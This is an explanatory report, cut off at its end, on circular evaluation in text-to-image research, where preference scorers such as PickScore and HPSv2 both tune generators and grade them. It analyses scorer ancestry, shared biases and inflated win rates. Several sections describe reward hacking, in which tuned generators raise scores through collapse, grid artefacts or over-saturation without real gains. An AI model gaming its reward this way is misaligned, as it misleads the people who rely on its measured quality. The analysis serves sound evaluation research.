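# Circular evaluation: when learned preference scorers both train and grade generative models

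## Preference scorers and their two jobs

A preference scorer is a model trained on human choices or ratings that gives an image, a translation or a passage of text a number meant to predict how much people like it. Developers use these scorers to tune generative models so that their outputs score higher, and they also report the scores as evidence that the tuned models are better. If they use the same scorer for both jobs, or a closely related one for each, the evaluation is circular. Tuning may have raised the score without making people like the outputs more, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

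A recent text-to-image study shows the usual pattern. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on PickScore, a scorer trained on the choices of people using a public image-generation website. After 100 updates, they generated 1,000 images from the 200 test prompts in DrawBench. The mean PickScore rose from 22.35 to 23.70. The mean score on HPSv2.1, a release of the Human Preference Score v2 that was also trained on human choices, rose from 0.280 to 0.319, although HPSv2.1 was not used in the tuning.

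The HPSv2.1 figure may not be outside confirmation. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, tuned the same generator on PickScore and other rewards and described HPSv2 as an "independent" control metric. PickScore is here the training scorer, the one whose output is used to tune the generator or to select its outputs or training data. HPSv2.1 is a grading scorer, one used to report how good the result is. It is also a held-out scorer, because it was not used in the tuning. A held-out scorer may still share errors with the training scorer if both belong to the same scorer family, a group of scorers that share a pretrained network, preference data or a developer.

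### From choices to a number

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected PickScore's training data through a website. A user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image, and the user chooses again. PickScore was trained on a version of the data with 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt, then split the rankings into 136,892 pairs. Each scorer's scale comes from fitting the model to these comparisons, not from people scoring images on that scale.

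The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. Write $s(x,a)$ for the score of image $a$ given prompt $x$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,a) - s(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each pair in which a person chose $a$ over $b$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(s(x,a) - s(x,b))$.

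Suppose the network gives $a$ a score of 21.5 and $b$ a score of 20.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks $a$ is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person picked $a$ and 1.31 if they picked $b$, and in the second case the update narrows the gap. A gap of 2 would predict 0.88, and a gap of zero would predict 0.5. Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as half a vote for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

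In this model, predictions depend only on the difference between two images' scores. Adding five points to every image's score for a given prompt changes no prediction, so a mean PickScore of 22.35 is only meaningful in comparison with another model's mean on the same prompts. In the opening case, tuning raised the mean PickScore by 1.35 points. If the two means are treated as the scores of a single pair of images, the formula predicts that people would choose the tuned model's image about 79 percent of the time, but this prediction comes from the same scorer whose scores the tuning raised.

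PickScore is a useful but fallible predictor of users' choices. On choices it had not trained on, it reached 70.5 percent accuracy, counting half a point when only the user or only the scorer called a tie. Human experts who had not written the prompts reached 68.0 percent, and random guessing 56.8. The test images did not come from generators tuned against PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that, compared with the network they started from, PickScore often favours the prettier image, sometimes even when that image is less faithful to the prompt.

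Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, object to the Bradley-Terry model itself because human preferences can be cyclic. People can prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a single score per image cannot represent that. The field has mostly stayed with Bradley-Terry anyway. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore, ImageReward and the newer HPSv3 as Bradley-Terry models, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) still treats the formulation as standard.

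The double use goes back to the papers that introduced these scorers. Kirstain and colleagues recommended PickScore for evaluating future generators and also used it to select images. Xu and colleagues proposed ImageReward as an automatic metric and introduced a method for tuning generators against it.

### Four ways to push a generator up the scale

Best-of-n selection needs no training. The generator makes n images for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues selected from 64 images, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used best-of-16 as a baseline. Selected images can also become training data. *FlowCPO* (2026) filters a fine-tuning set by PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore (a measure of how well an image matches its text), then reports results on all three. Selection raises the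 mean score even if the scorer returns random but repeatable numbers. With PickScore, the gain was at least partly real, because Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred the selected image to the plain model's output 71.4 percent of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of images, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a substitution. Where the scorer's output stood, there is now a measure of how much more probable the generator makes an image than a frozen reference copy does:

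$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(b\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. Minimising the loss shifts probability towards preferred images. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise over many steps, so these probabilities can't be computed directly. Diffusion-DPO, the version for images, uses the model's error in predicting the noise instead. A scorer can supply the preference labels. Hu and colleagues generate eight images per prompt, rank them with five scorers, average the ranks, and label the best image as preferred and the worst as rejected.

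In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, each noise-removal step counts as a random action. Flow-GRPO, a method that many recent papers use as a baseline, generates a group of images for one prompt and scores them all. It then makes the steps behind above-average images more probable and the steps behind below-average ones less so. The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

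where $y$ is a generated image and the KL divergence measures how far the generator's distribution has moved from the original. The constant $\beta$ therefore sets a price on drift, the distance between the tuned model's outputs and the base model's. McAllister and colleagues set this penalty aside in their main experiments because it can mask differences between algorithms. The method needs only the score, so an object detector or a live person can take the scorer's place.

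The remaining route, backpropagation through the sampler, works because most scorers are neural networks. A developer can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score, then carry that gradient back through the noise-removal steps to the generator's weights. ReFL, Xu and colleagues' version, introduces the gradient at one randomly chosen late step. Clark and colleagues first backpropagated through the whole chain, then found that going back through only the last step used computation most efficiently. On a scorer of aesthetic quality, their approach was more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Saini and colleagues' method in the opening case is a hybrid that moves a finished image slightly along the score's gradient, accepts the change only if the gain exceeds a penalty on the distance moved, and trains the generator towards the result.

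None of these routes includes a check that people prefer the new images. Reward hacking means raising the training score in ways that leave true quality unchanged or worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it a little more narrowly, requiring performance on the true objective to degrade. Clark and colleagues ran into it early, when their images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of a high-scoring picture. McAllister and colleagues saw Flow-GRPO, trained on a combined reward, produce grid-like patterns that were severe at one point in training and gone five epochs later. They concluded that the reward probably penalised the patterns, but only weakly.

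Reward hacking is a fault in the generator, whereas circular evaluation is a fault in the measurement, and either can occur without the other. In Saini and colleagues' sample pictures, a grasshopper and a moustache appear during tuning. This looks like a real improvement, but grading it with PickScore would still be circular. Circularity becomes harmful when the two faults occur together, because an image that gets an undeserved score in training gets it again in grading.

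### Mean scores and win rates

Papers report scorer results as mean scores or win rates. The mean score is the average over a set of test prompts, as in the opening case. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image outscores the image from a specified rival. For example, *Linear-DPO* (2026) reports win rates over 2,532 prompts for each scorer, along with an overall rate.

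A scorer's win rate counts every higher score as a win, however small the margin, so it is easy to misread as the share of people who would prefer the winning model's images. Suppose tuning adds 0.1 points to every image's score. The tuned model then wins 100 percent of comparisons, while the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose its images 52.5 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and raised its mean PickScore on one prompt set from 20.68 to 21.48, with a PickScore win rate of 81.6 percent against the original model. A gap of 0.8 points corresponds to a predicted human preference of about 69 percent. So even if PickScore's predictions are accurate, the reported win rate overstates how often people would prefer the tuned model's images.

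The usual reason for grading this way is cost. Xu and colleagues wrote that human evaluation is "limited by labor costs and hard to scale up", and collecting their own annotations took two months. A scorer can also grade every checkpoint of a training run, and its score for a given image doesn't change over time. Comparability probably matters at least as much. Once a paper has published results on a panel of metrics, later papers can copy those results and add their own. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) reused the eight-metric panel from *DiffusionNFT* (2025) for this purpose.

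The human studies that authors do run can be tiny. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used 30 prompts, and an author judged each comparison once. At that size, the margin of error on a win rate near one half is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. In a separate experiment, McAllister or a co-author judged 3,200 image pairs in about four hours, roughly four and a half seconds a pair, to provide a live training signal. One person's quick verdicts are no substitute for a blind panel, but they weaken the argument that human studies take too much labour. They suggest that most laboratories could collect a few thousand human comparisons of a finished model, though not of every checkpoint.

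### How close the grader stands to the trainer

Circularity comes in degrees, and the plainest case is grading a model with the same scorer used to train it. Wang and Pang report in their abstract that their model matches or exceeds DiffusionNFT's on seven of eight metrics. Five of those seven are rewards they trained on: PickScore, HPSv2.1, CLIPScore, a test of object composition and a text-reading test. Their results table shades the training rewards in grey, but the count in the abstract doesn't separate them from the other metrics. Hu and colleagues label their training pairs with five scorers and grade with the same five. They list the reliance on five scorers as a limitation and propose adding more, which would leave even fewer scorers that played no part in training.

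Grading with the same scorer used in training is defensible when a paper is about optimisation algorithms, as many of these are. If two methods train on one scorer with equal budgets, their final scores show which method optimises it better. Saini and colleagues make such a comparison, with PickScores of 24.03 for their method, 23.92 for ReFL and 23.43 for DiffusionNFT. These scores are sound evidence about the optimisers, but the evaluation becomes circular when someone cites them to show that the pictures got better, or compares them with the score of a model that never trained on the scorer.

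Two scorers may be trained on the same preference data. Their networks can make different errors, but both inherit any peculiarities of the people, prompts and images behind that data. Scorers in the same series have a similar but looser link. *HPSv3++* (2026) tunes generators on HPSv3 or on its own successor to HPSv3, and grades them with HPSv2 as the measure of human preference.

Two scorers are also linked if they share a backbone, the pretrained network that a developer fine-tunes into a scorer. Hong and colleagues note that PickScore and HPSv2, the scorers in the opening case, both start from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. If CLIP's image encoder barely registers some defect, both scorers are likely to miss it, no matter how different the human choices they were later trained on. HPSv2 is therefore held out in that case but not fully independent of PickScore.

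The last degree, a shared judge family, applies to general models that developers prompt to judge outputs. McAllister and colleagues took one of their rewards from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. They asked it whether an image matched its caption and computed the reward from the odds of "Yes" against "No". Even a larger or newer grader from the same developer may have similar training data and judge in similar ways.

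Some designs separate the two jobs more. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* builds its training pairs with a text-reading program and keeps HPSv3 and other evaluators for the final test, so a generator that exploits flaws in the text reader would not obviously score higher on HPSv3. But Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, warn that automated evaluators may share assumptions with the training objective. If the training and evaluation scores rise together, it is still unclear whether users benefit.

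Circularity can arise even when no scorer is used in training. The original Diffusion-DPO learns directly from the human labels in Pick-a-Pic, and *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) contrasts this reliance on manual annotation with DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic. When a paper grades Diffusion-DPO with PickScore, as *Linear-DPO* does, the grader technically meets the definition of held-out, but both models are Bradley-Terry fits to the same set of human choices. If the website's users favoured saturated colour or dramatic lighting, the generator has learned to produce it and PickScore has learned to reward it.

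This is a milder problem than tuning on PickScore itself. The generator never received PickScore's output, so it could not learn to exploit that network's particular mistakes, but both share the slant of the labels. Whether that slant is an error depends on the claim. A high PickScore is relevant evidence that Pick-a-Pic's users would like the new images better, but using it to claim that people in general would counts the same few thousand users twice.

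## How related the common image scorers are, and how far they agree

Pick-a-Pic links PickScore to generators that never trained on PickScore's output. The scorers are linked to each other in similar ways. The table shows the ancestry of the image scorers this report mentions most often.

| Scorer | Year | Backbone | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14, image encoder only | Ratings of photographs and generated images; ignores the prompt |
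| HPS | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25,205 choices by 2,659 users of a Discord server |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from annotators' rankings |
| PickScore | 2023 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 comparisons by users of the Pick-a-Pic site |
| HPSv2 (later updated as HPSv2.1) | 2023 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices by paid annotators |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million annotated comparisons |
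| UnifiedReward | 2025 | A multimodal language model | Comparisons and single ratings from several tasks |

### Backbones, prompts and people

The three HPS models are the most obviously related. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built the first from users' choices on the Stable Foundation Discord server, where a bot offered up to four images and users picked one to refine. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) replaced these volunteers with 57 contractors. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) kept the second dataset's prompts and added images from newer generators and Midjourney, along with real photographs. Xiaoshi Wu, Keqiang Sun and Hongsheng Li co-wrote all three papers.

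Clark and colleagues report that HPSv2 and PickScore share the same version of CLIP, OpenCLIP ViT-H. The fine-tuning can be light. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, which took under an hour on eight GPUs. The total, 512,000 comparisons, is less than one pass through their data. For the original HPS, Wu, Sun and colleagues changed only the last ten layers of the image encoder and the last six of the text encoder.

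ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network that relates images to text, and HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. Both are therefore less closely related to PickScore than HPSv2 is. (*Arena-T2I Hard* lists the later Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's backbone, but Ma and colleagues themselves report Qwen2-VL.)

Three scorers with the same backbone, CLIP ViT-H, reached nearly the same accuracy despite being trained on different preference datasets. On Ma and colleagues' test pairs, HPSv2 picked the human-preferred image 65.3 percent of the time and PickScore 65.6 percent, while a CLIP ViT-H that Ma and colleagues trained on HPSv3's data reached 63.5 percent. With Qwen2-VL as the backbone, accuracy was 76.9 percent at 7 billion parameters but only 66.3 percent at 2 billion, which suggests that size accounts for much of the gain.

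The preference data also matter. On Pick-a-Pic's test pairs, PickScore, which was trained on preferences from that site's users, scored 70.5 percent, while HPSv2 scored 63.8 percent and the CLIP network trained on HPSv3's data scored 63.9 percent.

Several of the datasets draw on the same sources. ImageReward's prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and images from the same Discord server that supplied HPS. Most of HPSv2's training prompts also come from DiffusionDB. ChatGPT rewrote them to remove style words, and HPSv3 inherited the rewritten prompts. The style words were removed because they were so common. Wu, Hao and colleagues found the illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name in about 15 percent of DiffusionDB's prompts, and "artstation", a site where artists post portfolios, in 28.5 percent.

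PickScore's prompts come from a separate source, users whom Kirstain and colleagues recruited through several social networks, but they are skewed in their own way. Prompts that recur more than 50 times account for 34.9 percent of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, so Kirstain and colleagues gave repeated prompts less weight in training.

The LAION aesthetic predictor, the oldest scorer in the table, helped select photographs for the dataset of one of the newest, HPSv3. Ma and colleagues ran it over the candidates and kept the top 10 percent in each category. Developers also used it to filter Stable Diffusion's training images, so it has influenced both the generators and the data behind a scorer that grades them.

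### How often people agree with each other

Inconsistency in human choices limits how accurately a scorer can predict them. Wu, Sun and colleagues asked participants to judge 398 pairs of images, each with one image from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion for the same prompt. Participants agreed with each other 63.5 percent of the time. HPS agreed with them 61.5 percent of the time and plain CLIP 56.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The human figure has a margin of 4.3 points either way, so HPS may agree with participants as often as they agree with each other.

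It is tempting to treat 63.5 percent as the ceiling for any scorer, but the true ceiling is probably higher. Suppose that in every pair a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular image. Two people then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

while a scorer that always picks the popular image agrees with a random person with probability $q$. If the first quantity is 0.635, then $q$ is about 0.76. At the other extreme, people might be unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the rest. In that case even the best possible scorer would match individuals only 63.5 percent of the time. The ceiling for these 398 pairs lies somewhere between 63.5 and 76 percent, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread.

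A scorer can predict a user's choice better than another person can because it has learned from many users' choices. In a separate test on 5,000 Discord choices, HPS identified the user's pick among up to four images 43.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for human participants and 26.1 percent for random guessing. PickScore's narrow lead over human experts has the same explanation. Kirstain and colleagues explain that their experts were friends and colleagues who did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. PickScore has no access to the user's intention either, but it has learned from the choices of thousands of users.

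Agreement also depends on which generators made the images. Ten annotators ranked every group of images in HPSv2's test set. They agreed 93.1 percent of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2 percent of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The lowest figure for any two models was 61.6 percent. Agreement is likely to be near the bottom of this range for a generator and its tuned version, so scorers often grade tuning gains on the comparisons where people agree least.

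For newer generators, Ma and colleagues report an average annotator "convergence" of 76.5 percent, against 59.9 percent for HPSv2's dataset. The 59.9 percent is lower than every pairwise rate that Wu, Hao and colleagues published for their own test set, so the two papers must be measuring different things. The 76.5 percent also doesn't obviously limit HPSv3's accuracy, which is 76.9 percent, because accuracy compares the scorer with one label per pair, and each label pools the votes of 9 to 19 annotators. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with more than 95 percent confidence. If their test pairs passed a similar filter, a perfect scorer would get close to 100 percent.

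### Ranking models is easier than ranking images

Ma and colleagues measured how often each scorer picks the human-preferred image from a pair, and how closely its ranking of 11 generators by average score matches the human ranking. The last column is a Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic pairs (%) | HPSv2 test pairs (%) | HPSv3 test pairs (%) | Ranking of generators |
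|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 0.94 |

ImageReward chose correctly on only 58.6 percent of the newest pairs, yet its ranking of whole generators has a 0.77 correlation with the human ranking. The ranking is more reliable because it averages over many prompts. If a scorer prefers the better generator's image on 55 percent of prompts, its choice on any one prompt is little better than chance. Over 1,000 independent prompts, though, the better generator will win the majority about 99.9 percent of the time.

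However, averaging only removes errors that vary from image to image. If a scorer gives bright images an extra half point, a generator that makes every image bright keeps that half point no matter how many prompts the test includes. A high correlation across generators shows that such biases did not dominate among the generators tested, but it is weak evidence about a generator tuned to exploit them.

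The ranking task was also fairly easy. The 11 generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0, with a mean HPSv3 score of −0.24, to Kolors, with 10.55, and much of a scorer's correlation comes from distinguishing old models from new ones. Similarly, Kirstain and colleagues found in 2023 that PickScore's ranking of nine models correlated 0.917 with that of human experts, although it got roughly three in ten of Pick-a-Pic's individual comparisons wrong.

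*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) looked at single images instead. It correlated 12 metrics with human scores on 2,400 images in eight categories, such as colour, counting and object placement. PickScore's correlations ranged from 0.14 for three-dimensional placement to 0.52 for texture. HPS's ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 and ImageReward's from 0.39 to 0.73, while the aesthetic predictor's were all below 0.20.

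The human scores in that study measure how well an image follows its prompt, which is only one part of preference, and the generators are old. Even so, plain CLIP did better than PickScore in seven of the eight categories. That fits Kirstain and colleagues' own observation that PickScore sometimes favors beauty over following the prompt.

### Scorers compared with each other

Fewer papers report how scorers correlate with one another. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports some correlations for a new scorer built from Stable Diffusion and trained on Pick-a-Pic. They compare score gaps, meaning the score of the image the user chose minus the score of the one the user rejected, across the same test pairs. The new scorer's gaps correlated only 0.13 with the aesthetic predictor's and 0.23 with CLIP's.

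These correlations changed a great deal with the choice of training pairs. When the network was trained only on pairs in which the chosen image also won on the aesthetic predictor, CLIP and a question-answering metric, its correlation with the aesthetic predictor rose to 0.49 and its correlation with CLIP fell to 0.10. With a looser aesthetic filter, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.45 respectively. The same network can therefore agree or mildly disagree with the aesthetic predictor, depending on which pairs from the dataset it is trained on.

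In the full Pick-a-Pic dataset, the image the user chose has the lower aesthetic score in nearly half of the pairs and the lower CLIP score in about 40 percent. It scores lower on at least one of the two in over 70 percent. If the two scores were unrelated, this last figure would be about 70 percent ($1 - 0.5 \times 0.6$). The aesthetic predictor and CLIP therefore behave almost independently on these pairs, although both use a CLIP image encoder.

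Two scorers can therefore share a backbone without being interchangeable. They may disagree about most images and still make the same mistake on a particular kind. A low overall correlation does not rule this out, because a rare shared mistake hardly affects it.

### Opposed biases

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe HPSv2 and PickScore as nearly opposite. They tuned two inpainting models, which fill in a masked part of an image, on preference labels from different scorers and inspected the results. HPSv2's labels led to bright lighting, crowded detail and vivid colour, while PickScore's led to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colour.

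The evidence about HPSv2 is stronger because Hong and colleagues also got vivid, over-saturated images when they trained a different generator on HPSv2 with a different method.

Studies disagree about how PickScore affects images. Ma and colleagues used several scorers to pick the best image over repeated rounds of generation. Using PickScore led to excessive colour saturation, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues saw. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues found that tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour.

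Shen and colleagues partly explain this by suggesting that a scorer's bias shows up differently in different generators. Of their two models, PickScore suited the one that already produced vibrant images, and HPSv2 suited the one that produced plain images. All of these descriptions come from looking at sample pictures. Measuring brightness and saturation on a fixed set of images would give stronger evidence.

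If the two biases really are opposed, HPSv2 is a better check on PickScore than you would expect from their shared backbone, at least for colour and lighting. A generator that gained PickScore points by dimming its images would tend to lose points on HPSv2. HPSv2 would still not reveal errors that both scorers inherit from CLIP.

### Biases that several scorers share

Several scorers give high marks to clean, polished images even when the prompt asks for something else. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tests this with prompts for deliberately unattractive images. For each prompt, the scorers rate two images, one conventional and one in the requested style. PickScore rated the requested style higher 85.1 percent of the time, ImageReward 76.2 percent and HPSv2.1 only 56.5 percent. PickScore has the same bias as HPSv2.1 but much less of it, which is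 further evidence that fine-tuning data can make two scorers with the same backbone behave quite differently.

Ba and colleagues argue for a different shared bias, against images with more detail than the prompt mentions. CLIP scores an image by the similarity between a vector for the image and a vector for the text. They approximate the score of image $v$ for text $t$ as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}},$$

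where $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text have in common, and $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the totals in each. Take a prompt with one unit of information. A plain image that contains one unit in total and shares 0.8 of it with the prompt scores 0.8. A richer image might share 0.9 units but contain 2.25 in total, and it would score only $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$. It covers the prompt better and still gets the lower score, because everything the prompt did not mention enlarges the denominator.

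This is a heuristic, since a learned similarity need not behave like a ratio of information, and test results only partly support it. Ba and colleagues took pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic and added a third image to each, made by a recent generator from a more elaborate version of the prompt. They counted the third image as the best. A scorer that penalises extra detail should rank the third image above the user's choice less often than it ranks the user's choice above the rejected image.

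Between the two comparisons, CLIP's accuracy falls from 64.3 to 52.8 percent and ImageReward's from 64.6 to 58.0. PickScore's accuracy stays about the same (74.8 and 75.4 percent), and HPSv2's rises from 67.0 to 71.6. The penalty looks real for plain CLIP and ImageReward, but fine-tuning on human choices seems to have removed most of it from the other two. Another weakness is that Ba and colleagues inferred the quality of the third images from how they made them, rather than from people's votes.

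### PickScore on the strongest generators

Most of the scorers in the first table were trained on images far worse than those current generators produce. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of Stable Diffusion XL. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) ran a rescaled version of PickScore on 307,772 images from four strong recent models (Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage). The four models' mean scores fell between 0.887 and 0.907, and the standard deviation of each model's scores was under 5 percent of its mean.

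For comparison, Yu and Lu used GenEval 2, a benchmark that checks each object, count, attribute and relation in a prompt separately. Its mean scores ranged from 0.734 to 0.829, with standard deviations of 18 to 23 percent of the mean. Yu and Lu conclude that PickScore has saturated and gives strong generators almost nothing to learn from.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean is a poor measure when a score's zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score changes the ratio. A fairer measure divides the gap between the top and bottom models by the standard deviation of scores within a model. For PickScore, the gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.042, so the ratio is about 0.5. For GenEval 2, the ratio is about 0.6. By this measure, PickScore separates the four models only slightly less well than GenEval 2, the benchmark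 meant to replace it.

Yu and Lu also found that PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked two images for the same prompt in the same order only 52.5 to 56.7 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance. GenEval 2 measures correctness, not preference, so its scores need not match PickScore's closely. But users usually want an image that matches their prompt, and on strong generators a higher PickScore is hardly any evidence that it does.

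Ma and colleagues found that HPSv2 also gave identical scores to several top models (Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev), and they cite this as a reason to prefer HPSv3. But on their own benchmark, HPSv3 scores the first two only 0.01 points apart, at 10.27 and 10.26, so these models may simply be close in quality.

### A test with known flaws

People can disagree about which of two images from good generators is better. Hong and colleagues avoided most of this disagreement by collecting 202 pairs in which, by human judgement, one image was clean and the other had a visible structural fault, such as duplicated limbs, warped objects or two things fused into one. For each pair, a scorer got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

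| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM (match to prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
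| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would land within about 0.07 of 0.50 most of the time, so HPSv2's result is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing, which means they tended to score the flawed images higher on this set. For a prompt that asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. That gap of 0.063 is larger than the 0.039 that the tuning run in the opening case gained on HPSv2.

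ImageReward and UnifiedReward have similar accuracies but fail in different ways. ImageReward nearly always gives the two images different scores, but it ranks about a third of the pairs backwards. UnifiedReward gives both images the same score in 92 pairs and ranks 78 percent of the rest correctly. Reversed scores do more harm in training than ties, because they reward the generator for producing a fault, while ties only fail to discourage it.

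Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a Qwen2.5-VL model with a prompt they optimised to tell clean images from flawed ones. Its 0.80 shows that a model can detect many of these faults when prompted to look for them. The test did not include PickScore or HPSv3. PickScore has the same backbone as HPSv2 and might well share its weakness, but that is a guess until someone tests it on the pairs.

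Hong and colleagues call the result a systematic blind spot in current scorers, though ImageReward's 0.68 shows that the blind spot is not total. Of the 202 pairs, the aesthetic predictor preferred the flawed image in 118 and HPSv2 in 94. Those counts add up to 212, so the two scorers must have made the same mistake on at least ten pairs.

### Why comparing scorers cannot reveal a common error

On those ten or more pairs, someone who had only the two scores would have seen agreement and taken it as reassurance. To see why this is unavoidable, write the score that scorer $i$ gives to image $x$ as

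$$s_i(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e_i(x).$$

Here $q$ is the quality that people would report, $b$ is an error common to all the scorers, and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to scorer $i$. Subtracting one scorer's output from another's gives

$$s_1(x) - s_2(x) = e_1(x) - e_2(x).$$

The common error has cancelled out. Disagreement between scorers carries information about their separate errors and none about $b$.

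Suppose a clean image deserves a 6 and a flawed one deserves a 4, but every scorer adds 3 points for a saturated sky, which only the flawed image has. If we ignore the scorers' separate errors, they all give the clean image a 6 and the flawed one a 7, so they agree perfectly but rank the two images in the wrong order.

With enough scorers, their separate errors average out but the shared error $b$ remains, so the average is a very precise measurement of $q + b$ rather than of quality $q$ alone. Correlation can't separate the two either, because scorers correlate highly whether they both track quality or both track the same error. A large shared error can even raise the correlation and make the scorers look more trustworthy.

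Finding $b$ requires a measurement that does not contain it. Researchers can ask people to look at the images, or they can start from images with known faults, as Hong and colleagues did. The second method is easier to repeat, but it finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include.

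## Why a shared error inflates the measured gain

A simple model illustrates how much a shared error can add to a reported gain, though no real scorer behaves exactly like this. Let $Q$ be an output's true quality, meaning the average score people would give it. The training scorer gives $T = Q + e_1$ and the grading scorer gives $G = Q + e_2$. The two errors have equal variance and correlation $r$, they are independent of $Q$, and all the variables are Gaussian with mean zero. If each error is the sum of a common term and an independent one, as in the previous section's formula, $r$ is the share of the error variance that comes from the common term.

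In a Gaussian model, selecting outputs with a high $T$ raises any other quantity in proportion to its covariance with $T$. The covariance of $Q$ with $T$ is $\mathrm{var}(Q)$. The covariance of $G$ with $T$ is larger, because it also includes the shared part of the errors. For an output with $T = t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid T=t] = \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(e)}\,t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid T=t] = \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)+r\,\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(e)}\,t.$$

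Dividing the first by the second gives the real share of the gain that the grading scorer reports:

$$\text{real share} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{var}(Q) + r\,\mathrm{var}(e)}.$$

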